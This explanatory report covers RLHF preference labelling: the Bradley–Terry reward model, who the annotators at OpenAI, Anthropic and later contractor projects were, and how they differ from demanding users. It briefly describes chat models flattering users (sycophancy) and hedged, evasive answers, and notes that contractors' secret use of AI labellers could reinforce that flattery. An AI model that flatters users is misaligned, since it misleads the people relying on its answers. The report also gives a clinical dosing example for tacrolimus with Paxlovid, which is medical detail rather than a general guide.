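# Preference annotators and demanding users: who labels the training data, who tests deployed models hardest, and what the difference does to reward models

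## What is a preference label, and how can labellers differ from users?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as programs that predict the next word of a text. Further training, based partly on human judgement, turns them into assistants. Developers pay people, known as annotators or labellers, to read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then trains the chat model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

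The users who test a deployed model hardest are often not the people who labelled its training data. A hospital pharmacist with a dosing question, or a novelist three hundred messages into one conversation, may need something from an answer that no annotator looked for. How this difference could affect the model depends on how each label is used.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the standard public account, describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts (the requests put to the model) came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's web page for trying out models, but the labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, wrote prompts themselves for the very first version. The labellers also wrote good answers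 to some of the prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields one preference label, so ranking four answers yields six labels and ranking nine yields 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge each comparison in most cases.

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. To connect these numbers with the choices people made, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has some positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the usual form:

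P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores counts. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the labels:

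loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Picking B also pushes the scores together nearly three times as strongly as picking A pushes them apart. If three out of four annotators who see this pair choose A, and the model is free to fit the pair exactly, these opposing effects balance over many labels when the difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the developer had asked other people, and three out of four had chosen B, the difference would have settled at about −1.1.

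A preference label leaves out much of the annotator's judgement. Some early projects let annotators rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the rating to a simple choice between answers for training. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

In the last stage the chat model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the algorithm maximises is, in outline,

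r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the chat model in training and π₀ the same model before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, and β sets its weight. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The annotators' choices therefore govern answers that no annotator has read, through whatever pattern the reward model found in the labels.

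We partly know how far that pattern carries over to other people. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the remaining fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 per cent on the training group to 69.6 per cent on the held-out group. For comparison, labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. But both groups came from the same team of contractors, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models would predict pharmacists' preferences.

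RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AI models now supply many preference labels. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Prompts, judgement and conditions

Labellers and users can differ over a request like this invented one. A hospital pharmacist writes that a kidney-transplant patient on tacrolimus has COVID-19 and will start Paxlovid tomorrow, and asks what to do about the tacrolimus. Tacrolimus stops the body from rejecting the new organ. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which blocks the enzyme that breaks tacrolimus down. Boland, Devresse and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptative Strategy of Immunosuppressive Drugs Dosage Adjustments When Combined With Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir* that exposure to tacrolimus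 can rise as much as fifty-fold. French medical societies advise stopping tacrolimus 12 hours before the first dose of Paxlovid and restarting it on day 7.

Imagine two answers. Answer A tells the pharmacist to continue tacrolimus as usual, because transplant patients should never interrupt their anti-rejection medicine, and lists symptoms to watch for. Answer B gives the French schedule in two lines. Answer A sounds more careful, but it is dangerous. Tang, Li and Song (2023), in *Optimizing the use of nirmatrelvir/ritonavir in solid organ transplant recipients with COVID-19*, found tacrolimus toxicity in 4 per cent of patients whose doctors had paused or cut their immunosuppressants, against 78 per cent of those who kept taking tacrolimus. The second figure comes from nine published cases, mostly of people who ended up in hospital, so it can't be used to estimate the risk for patients in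 general, but all nine had far too much of the drug in their blood.

A *difference in prompts* arises if no annotator sees a request like this one. The reward model then has to score A and B by their likeness to answers to more ordinary medical questions, where advice to keep taking one's medicine is probably better. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* notes that language models handle common drug-interaction questions well but fail on rare interactions and on guidelines newer than their training data. This finding is about what language models know, and reward models may behave differently, but it suggests that labels could be scarcest where the chat model most needs correcting.

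A *difference in judgement* arises if an annotator does see the request but prefers A, where the pharmacist would have chosen B. Some evidence suggests that laypeople can make this mistake. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to grade the answers for accuracy. They then showed non-experts a mixture of doctors' answers and AI answers that the physicians had graded high or low. The non-experts rated the low-graded answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were no better than chance at telling which answers came from a doctor. However, the model was an early one, "low" included answers that the physicians merely doubted, and participants rated answers one at a time, whereas a preference annotator compares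 two. The study therefore makes it plausible that annotators make this mistake, but doesn't show how often they do.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI generally told their labellers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This keeps bad labels out of the data but leaves those questions unlabelled, so labellers and users differ in which prompts they cover rather than in how they judge the responses.

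Hiring pharmacists as annotators would deal with both, but a *difference in conditions* could remain. The annotator reads B, recognises the French schedule, marks it as better and moves on to the next item. The pharmacist on the ward has to deal with what happens when a patient follows it. Among the patients whom Boland and colleagues followed, tacrolimus levels stayed steady during the Paxlovid course and then often rose too high. Of 35 patients with a blood test between days 8 and 12, 15 had levels above 15 nanograms per millilitre, against a median of about 5 before treatment. Their simulations favoured a more gradual return to the full dose, with half on day 8 and all of it from day 9. A pharmacist who comes back to the conversation on day 9 with an alarming test result has learned that B lacked a warning, which the annotator had no occasion to find out.

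Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers worked for pay, had not written the prompts, and could not see where an answer would be used. At one point the team asked them to flag potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would later use the answers. Lambert says it is an open problem whether preferences people express in a professional setting carry over to downstream users.

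### Four kinds of demanding user

The pharmacist is a *domain expert*, someone with professional knowledge of the subject of the request. A *heavy user* uses a model on many days or sends it many messages, whatever their ability. A *skilled user* refines requests and checks the answers, a habit some studies call AI fluency. People in *long sessions* have conversations or agent runs (in which the model carries out a task step by step) that last dozens to hundreds of turns.

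These groups overlap. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and grouped them by whether they used it on up to 10, 11 to 25, or at least 26 days. The most active group wrote more complex messages, brought more professional tasks and completed their tasks more often, though this last result is shaky because an AI model judged completion and two human checkers often disagreed about it. Heavy use does not seem to have produced much of this group's skill, since people who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations and individuals changed little over time.

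Even heavy use can be measured in more than one way. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of a tool for searching patients' health records, defined "power users" as the fifth of users with the most tasks per active day. Of these 527 people, 64 had used the tool on only one day, so a count of active days would have ranked them at the bottom. Similarly, the pharmacist may consult a chat model twice a year and have no particular skill with it, and the novelist in the three-hundredth turn may have no expertise in anything the model could get wrong, so a study of one group is weak evidence about another.

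Deliberate attackers also test models hard, but they are a separate case because developers intend the annotators' preferences to differ from the attackers'. For example, developers train models to withhold weapon designs from people who try to extract them.

### When is a gap a fault?

The annotator may prefer A while the pharmacist prefers B. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether this makes the label bad depends on what the annotators are there to do, which technical papers rarely spell out. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

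Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A good label is the one the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule any other. It therefore makes sense to choose annotators who agree with the designers and to test them against the designers' own labels. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since Ouyang and colleagues state that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Annotators in this role must follow their instructions. If the instructions favour cautious-sounding answers, an annotator who picks A has done the job, and any complaint should be directed at the designers.

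However, the same instructions also told labellers to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted. Coyne accepts that when designers want their model to meet an outside standard, they need annotators who can track that standard. A gap between labeller and user could therefore be a fault by OpenAI's own standard after all.

Under *evidence*, annotators give the designers information they lack. On matters of fact, the annotators must be competent. Coyne's example is judging whether a model has a medication dose right. Adding more annotators helps only if each is right more often than not. If three people judge independently and each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, their majority verdict will be right only about 35 per cent of the time. Evidence can also concern what a community believes, such as whether a phrase is offensive, and then the designers need a cross-section of that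 community rather than experts.

Under *authority*, annotators have a say because they represent other people, as members of a legislature do. Coyne finds this idea in jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer decide which groups' judgements count and in what proportion. The annotator pool must therefore be representative. Demanding users are a small share of the public, so a perfectly representative pool contains few of them, and its majority may differ from them without any fault in the data. Filling the pool with pharmacists would be a fault, because it would make the pool unrepresentative.

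Coyne assigns projects to roles largely by how their papers describe and justify them, which may not match what annotators have in mind as they work. OpenAI, for example, told annotators to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which left them to guess whose idea of harm to apply. Most requests also call for more than one role. In the tacrolimus case, the dose is a matter of fact and the tone is for the designers to decide, but the public might fairly claim a say in whether a chat model should give dosing advice at all. A preference label combines these judgments into one choice between A and B. Coyne proposes that developers collect separate labels for separate qualities, each from the people suited to judge it. That costs more, and someone must still decide how much accuracy should count against tone. Coyne replies that a single label already includes that trade-off,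 without anyone having chosen it.

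## Who writes the preference labels?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a fairly detailed account of the small team that labelled its data. The large developers have said much less since then, and most of what outsiders know about today's far larger workforces comes from journalists.

### Two small teams

Ouyang and colleagues found OpenAI's contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened candidates with four tests, none of which measured professional knowledge. In the first two, candidates marked texts as sensitive or not and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements. In the third, candidates wrote answers to delicate requests, and the researchers looked for a grade of 6 out of 7. In the fourth, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for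 which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, a question the team asked because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. The final choice was partly subjective.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic opened preference labelling to experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and then looked at who had done the most. About 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers judged these people by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, guessing that those who wrote well would also choose well between answers. Those who passed became "select" workers, and freelancers from Upwork brought the group to about 30.

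Anthropic did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Bai and colleagues report that when crowdworkers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better answer was harder to pick. Low scores may therefore reflect difficult topics rather than carelessness, and a developer who keeps only high-scoring annotators could lose the ones whose requests most resemble a demanding user's. The risk is smaller if all candidates judge the same items, as OpenAI's seem to have done.

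Both companies surveyed their annotators anonymously. Anthropic also surveyed a larger group of "general" workers, who mostly tried to provoke the model into harmful answers.

| | OpenAI (19 replies) | Anthropic, select (28 replies) | Anthropic, general (115 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven others 5% each | not reported | not reported |
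| Aged 18–24 | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| Aged 25–34 | 47% | 39% | 25% |
| Aged 35–44 | 11% | 43% | 34% |
| Aged 45–54 | 11% | 11% | 23% |
| Aged 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| No degree | 11% | 18% | 35% |
| First degree | 53% | 57% | 54% |
| Higher degree | 37% | 14% | 10% |

Only about half of OpenAI's team replied, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Both companies' workers were split almost evenly between men and women. At Anthropic, 68 per cent of the select group and 82 per cent of the general group were white.

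In the same year, Google's developers similarly acknowledged that the crowdworkers they used for their chatbot LaMDA might not fully reflect its users. For example, people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. They also observed that most of the people who deliberately tried to make LaMDA misbehave found common problems but missed rarer ones, which is more relevant to demanding users.

None of these groups was a cross-section of the public, but the published surveys don't show how much the annotators differed from demanding users. The surveys don't report the annotators' occupations, the subjects of their degrees, or how much they used language models in their own time (in 2022, few people outside the laboratories did).

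### What the instructions rewarded

OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In borderline evaluation cases, labellers were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task. That standard is sensible for many requests, but the pharmacist with the tacrolimus question wants an answer closer to what a colleague would give, and the novelist wants the kind an editor would give.

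Instructions to labellers can also affect how the finished model answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that this habit came partly from telling labellers to reward humility. Labellers would then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to favour them too. The team did not test this explanation. If it is right, the evasiveness some users noticed came from the researchers' instructions at least as much as from the labellers' own taste.

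Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to its crowdworkers' intuition. It did tell them that lying isn't helpful, asked them to check specific claims, and warned them that the model had no internet access and often invented web addresses. Bai and colleagues still found that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that did not work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but trying a link is one of the easiest checks. Fewer crowdworkers probably checked claims that take longer to look up, such as drug interactions.

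Pay may partly explain this. Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, but MTurk workers earned a fixed sum per task, which encouraged quicker conversations. They made up about half of the select group and usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of its comparisons each week. Upwork freelancers, who could earn by the hour, supplied the rest. Ouyang and colleagues do not state what OpenAI paid, but 17 of the 19 labellers who answered their survey agreed that it was fair.

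### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues gave a four-part answer to this question. The model reflects the preferences of the labellers, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It also reflects the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced the model too, because their requests determined most of the training data, and a customer may not want what the users of its product want. A company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. These customers were not typical even of people who used language models, because OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts.

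Customers wrote 80 per cent of the prompts used to train OpenAI's reward model, while contractors wrote the rest and supplied all the labels. Using customers' prompts narrows the difference between what labellers see and what people actually ask. But OpenAI left out requests sent through products that customers had built with its models. It also used at most 200 prompts from any one user and dropped prompts of more than 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words). Half of the remaining prompts were no longer than 64 tokens. There were good reasons for these limits (for example, the models could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time), but they reduced the number of prompts from heavy users and removed the longest requests.

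Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests, so they didn't have to guess what was meant, as OpenAI's labellers did. At each turn, they picked one of two replies and continued the conversation from it. But they were inventing requests for pay, and the researchers sent them ideas, such as asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points or pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it. A question about tacrolimus would appear only if one of a few dozen regular workers thought of it. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, and a three-hundred-message collaboration on a novel would hardly appear at all.

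### What later documents leave out

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the published documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developers hired, selected and prepared their annotators. The documents contained little information about this.

| Model family | What the documents disclose about annotators |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Recruitment, screening and demographics for InstructGPT; nothing from GPT-4 onwards |
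| Claude (Anthropic) | Recruitment and demographics in 2022; since Claude 3, mainly that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, and what kinds of task they do |
| Gemini (Google) | That Google considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects |
| Llama (Meta) | For Llama 2, tests of grammar, reading and judgement on sensitive topics; no numbers or demographics |
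| Gemma (Google) | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing |

Even the entry for Llama may overstate how much Meta tested its preference annotators, because the tests applied to people who wrote model answers and perhaps not to those who compared answers. Meanwhile, the datasets grew from the roughly 160,000 comparisons Anthropic published in 2022 to the roughly 1.4 million Meta collected for Llama 2 a year later.

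Chalkidis suggests several reasons why companies publish so little about annotation. They may be protecting a competitive advantage, or they may have shifted their attention to reasoning and agents and have nothing new to report. They also rely increasingly on training data written by AI models, and the newest documents for GPT and Claude do not explain whether or how developers used human preference data. A survey of documents can't show which of these reasons is correct, and a developer that publishes nothing about its annotators may still have chosen them carefully.

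The survey is less reliable on the 2022 teams. Chalkidis places 53 per cent of OpenAI's labellers in Southeast Asia, but that is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. OpenAI's published categories include no South Asian one, so some of the Bangladeshi respondents may have chosen Southeast Asian. Chalkidis also writes that the vast majority of annotators were under 35, but fewer than half of Anthropic's select workers and only a quarter of its general workers were. The survey also treats OpenAI's customers as a possible source of preference labels, although they had supplied only prompts. These errors do not affect the finding that developers now disclose much less.

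### Professionals and casual raters

Reporting from 2025 and 2026 shows laboratories paying for professional knowledge that OpenAI had not tested for in 2022. *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes Katya, who was out of work when she was recruited by Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. An AI interviewed her, and Mercor required her to install monitoring software. On her project, hundreds of people wrote requests that a chatbot user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. Managers called the customer only "the client", and Katya did not learn whose model she was training or what the project was for. She enjoyed the work, but someone in her position has little information about who will eventually use the model.

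OpenAI has sought out narrower specialities. For a project known internally as Stagecraft, the data company Handshake AI was offering freelancers at least $50 an hour in early 2026, according to project documents that journalists obtained. It wanted people to write tasks that reflected their real work, in fields such as animal husbandry, music composition and commercial flying. This could make annotators' prompts more like those of demanding users, because a pilot knows what pilots need to ask. However, neither Katya's project nor Stagecraft asked people to choose between two answers, so they don't show that professionals now write most preference labels.

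Cheaper and more general rating work continues alongside these projects. In February 2025, Nieman Lab described Partika, a journalist who found work through Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. In half-hour blocks, she read real, anonymised conversations from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and rated the answers against a list of criteria. For a cover letter, she checked that it included the experience named in the job description and that the grammar and tone were right. A journalist is well qualified to judge a cover letter, but the conversations often turned to literature, mathematics or health, where a user may know much more than the rater.

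Google's raters cover a similar range of subjects. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper report that describes thousands of people correcting chatbots on subjects from medicine to astrophysics. Google hires raters through other companies, including Accenture.

Developers hire annotators through intermediaries such as Scale AI, so a business deal can change who does the labelling. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale, which had supplied some of the original InstructGPT labellers. Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale and had hired away its chief executive, which raised concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' models. A developer that changes supplier may replace many of its annotators at once, and outsiders would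 usually have no way to tell, because the later documents rarely describe the annotators.

### Real conversations in Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes a more direct way for users' requests to reach annotators. It draws on leaked instructions, internal messages and real prompts to show how OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what each user seems to want, then rate and criticise a set of possible replies. Under one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also work on making ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that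 it also uses human review to improve its models.

This removes much of the difference in prompts. Contractors no longer have to imagine what people ask. Some users asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations private, so they plainly did not expect a human reader. Contractors can see whole conversations, and sometimes a summary of the user's past requests and possible location. The InstructGPT labellers lacked this context.

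Some difference in prompts probably remains, because some conversations are more likely to be rated than others. Contractors pick their tasks from a dashboard, so they may skip long or technical ones. They must also refer possible safety problems and personal information to someone else. OpenAI filters out personal details before any contractor sees a conversation, and it acknowledges that the filter sometimes removes too much. In a medical conversation, the filter might remove a detail that the right answer depends on, such as the date of a transplant.

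Using real prompts does much less to reduce the difference in judgement between contractors and users. Suppose the pharmacist's question reaches a contractor, who correctly writes that the user wants to know what to do about tacrolimus during a course of Paxlovid. The contractor may still prefer the answer that tells the patient to keep taking tacrolimus. The written summary can help OpenAI notice when a contractor has misread the request, but it doesn't give the contractor the pharmacology needed to judge the answers. In the procedure Cox describes, nobody asks the pharmacist which answer was better or whether the summary was right.

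Contractors and users also still work under different conditions. If Partika had been given the novelist's three hundred messages in one of her half-hour blocks at Outlier, she would have had six seconds to read each one and no time to rate anything. A contractor who reads the whole conversation can see how the user reacted to earlier answers, but the user has never seen the new replies that the contractor is comparing, so the conversation contains no evidence of how they would have worked out.

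### Raters who hand the work to a model

Eight days after the report on Project Lily, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work, raising doubts about whether all the ratings came from people. The article put the number of contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models in the thousands, a broader group than the hundreds in the earlier report. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Contractors Shouldn't Use AI to Evaluate AI Model, Says AI Company*, summarised the story for the technology site Gizmodo. He wrote of "a handful" of dismissals and said the contractors were supposed to review ChatGPT's answers but found it easier to feed the tasks to an AI.

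Developers also collect labels from AI models on purpose, but they choose the model, write its instructions and know which labels it produced. When a contractor secretly uses a model to do the labelling, its label goes into the data as a human judgement. If OpenAI pays someone to notice flattery and that person consults a model that rates flattering answers highly, the label may reinforce the flattery it was meant to correct.

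It is unclear how often contractors delegate their labels to a model. The dismissals count only the people OpenAI caught, and checking whether raters agree could miss others, since contractors who consult the same model will tend to give the same answers. A delegated label is not always worse. A contractor who knows nothing about transplant medicine might well choose the safer tacrolimus answer after asking a good model. But the model's opinion is a poor substitute for the contractor's own when the question is what a particular user wanted or whether a reply sounds right to a human reader.

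## Who puts the hardest demands on deployed models?

Developers log every request to a chat model, but the logs seldom include the user's profession and almost never show what happened after the user acted on the answer. Researchers looking for the most demanding users therefore have to rely on signs in the conversations, and which users they identify depends on which signs they choose.

### What "hard" can mean in a log

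Researchers can estimate how complex users' tasks are by having an AI model read each conversation. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate complexity from 1 to 5. Hicke and Tomlinson used a model to sort Bing Copilot conversations by purpose. They counted gathering material for a decision or writing a text as more complex than looking up a fact or finding a website.

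Conversation length is easier to measure, but its meaning depends on the product. In an Economic Index report on usage in spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and Cowork apps, while the median session producing one in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Counting turns makes the chat or Cowork user look far more demanding, although both users got the same kind of output.

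Anthropic also counted tokens, as a measure of how much computing each work conversation used. Tasks from the best-paid third of occupations took about twice as many tokens as tasks from the worst-paid third. Pharmacists' tasks were an outlier. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their work used about a twentieth as many tokens. The tacrolimus question fits this pattern. It takes a sentence or two to ask and two lines to answer well, so a developer who searched the logs for long or expensive conversations would miss it. (Anthropic matched conversations to occupations by task, so the people asking need not have been pharmacists.)

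Anthropic estimates users' expertise by having a model judge how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompt or, in Claude Code, how well the user seems to know the task. Both are guesses based on how people write, so they may underrate a specialist who writes plainly when in a hurry.

A deployed model's failures are hard to find. Researchers look for users who correct the model, repeat themselves or give up, and for firmer evidence such as failed software tests. But if a pharmacist thanks the model for a dangerous answer, the conversation looks like a success unless the model reviewing the transcript recognizes the error.

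### Most people ask for everyday things

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. About 70 per cent of use was unrelated to work. OpenAI classed 49 per cent of messages as asking for information or advice, 40 per cent as asking ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 per cent as expression, which covers play and personal reflection. Three quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing, while coding made up a small share. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025.

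More than a billion people now use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country over the past year. Images and other media, the fastest-growing use, reached 7.8 per cent of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, whereas InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers.

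These averages leave out many of the people most likely to bring professional problems to the models. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage themselves. It omits company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Users of different services also differ in income. Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed a representative panel of American adults in March and April 2026 and found that 60 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with half of all adults. The figure was 80 per cent among weekly Claude users and 37 per cent among Meta AI users. The Claude figure comes from only 201 people, but the low end of its margin of error is still 75 per cent. Much of the published evidence on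 skilled users and coding agents comes from Claude's logs, so it probably describes an unusually well-off group, at least in the United States.

### A small share of users does much of the work

Use varies widely even among people who pay the same price. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares ChatGPT Plus subscribers by reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI thinks this reflects harder questions, though someone who always chose a slower reasoning mode would also use more tokens. OpenAI was arguing that most people underuse AI, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap. But the comparison left out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, who may use ChatGPT even more intensively.

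The pattern is similar at work. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reported from OpenAI's 2025 enterprise study that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. The gap between companies is also growing. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks business customers by output tokens (text the models generate) per active user. In January the top tenth of firms generated 2.6 times as many as typical firms, and by June 8.3 times as many. Part of this increase must come from the spread of agents, which generate a lot of text for each instruction. By June, one agent, Codex, produced 64 per cent of business customers' output tokens.

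The most uneven figures are for individual accounts. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 1 per cent of active individual users had used Codex in the four weeks to mid-June 2026, but that Codex generated 16.5 per cent of all the text individual users received from OpenAI's two products. The average Codex user therefore received about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average individual user received from ChatGPT. If a developer chose conversations for annotators by picking accounts at random, the sample would include very few Codex users, whereas about one in six randomly chosen passages of output would come from them.

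The heaviest users of a model are not reliably the people who know most about their subject. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked 17 million ChatGPT messages to job titles at 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted the company version. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, and about 13 more a week than executives. The comparison covers only active users, some job titles were missing, and seniority is a rough guide to expertise. Still, if a hospital follows the same pattern, its most frequent user is more likely to be a new trainee than the senior pharmacist.

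### Heavy users of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson's study gives the clearest picture of how heavy users differ from everyone else, because it deliberately included many of them. As on most services, most people used Bing Copilot on only a few days, so a random sample would have contained few heavy users. Instead, they drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another group who were active on 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and about 813,000 conversations between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most people's records would start with their first conversations.

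People active on at least 26 days made up roughly half of this sample, far more than their share of the user base. The design is good for comparing groups, but it can't show how much of Copilot's total traffic came from heavy users.

People who were active on more days had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each, and wrote longer sentences. A larger share of their conversations was about programming and writing, and a smaller share was about travel, household repairs and help with electronics. These differences were moderate. Programming, for example, made up 5.1 per cent of conversations in the least active group and 8.9 per cent in the most active.

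Heavy users completed tasks more often than other users, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 15 for translation, but only about 4 for looking up facts. These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels of which tasks were completed, and those labels are unreliable. When the two researchers checked the labelling method on 300 public conversations from another service, they agreed with each other on 62 per cent of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. The model agreed with one researcher 52 per cent of the time and with the other 39 per cent.

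Those figures are worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked as many unfinished conversations as finished ones. After correcting for this, they estimated agreement of 72 and 81 per cent. But they also found that the model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no definite task and had, for instance, typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the request was. Heavy users may simply have made more concrete requests.

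### Do people become demanding users?

Today's casual users may not bring much harder requests next year, because Copilot users became only slightly more demanding with practice. Over a person's time with Copilot, messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex and completion rose by at most 2 per cent. The differences between activity groups were about ten times larger than these changes. The number of different purposes and topics people used Copilot for also fell by about 10 to 30 per cent between the first and last quarters of their active days.

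Across all Copilot users, factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 per cent of conversations in six months, while requests to write text rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Most of this change happened because people who joined later used Copilot differently from those who had joined earlier.

OpenAI's figures seem to contradict this, but the two studies measured variety differently. In OpenAI's sample of accounts opened since October 2025, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that can never fall, while Hicke and Tomlinson counted the kinds a person used in each period. Someone who tries many kinds of task once and then settles into three would show growth by OpenAI's measure and narrowing by theirs. The difference in counting doesn't explain the rise in messages,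 though that rise may have more to do with ChatGPT in 2026 than with how people's habits develop in general.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March Economic Index report, gives more support to the idea that people learn. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to be using it for work, and their prompts took more schooling to understand. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, in Claude's own assessment. That advantage shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after further adjustments for country, model and type of use.

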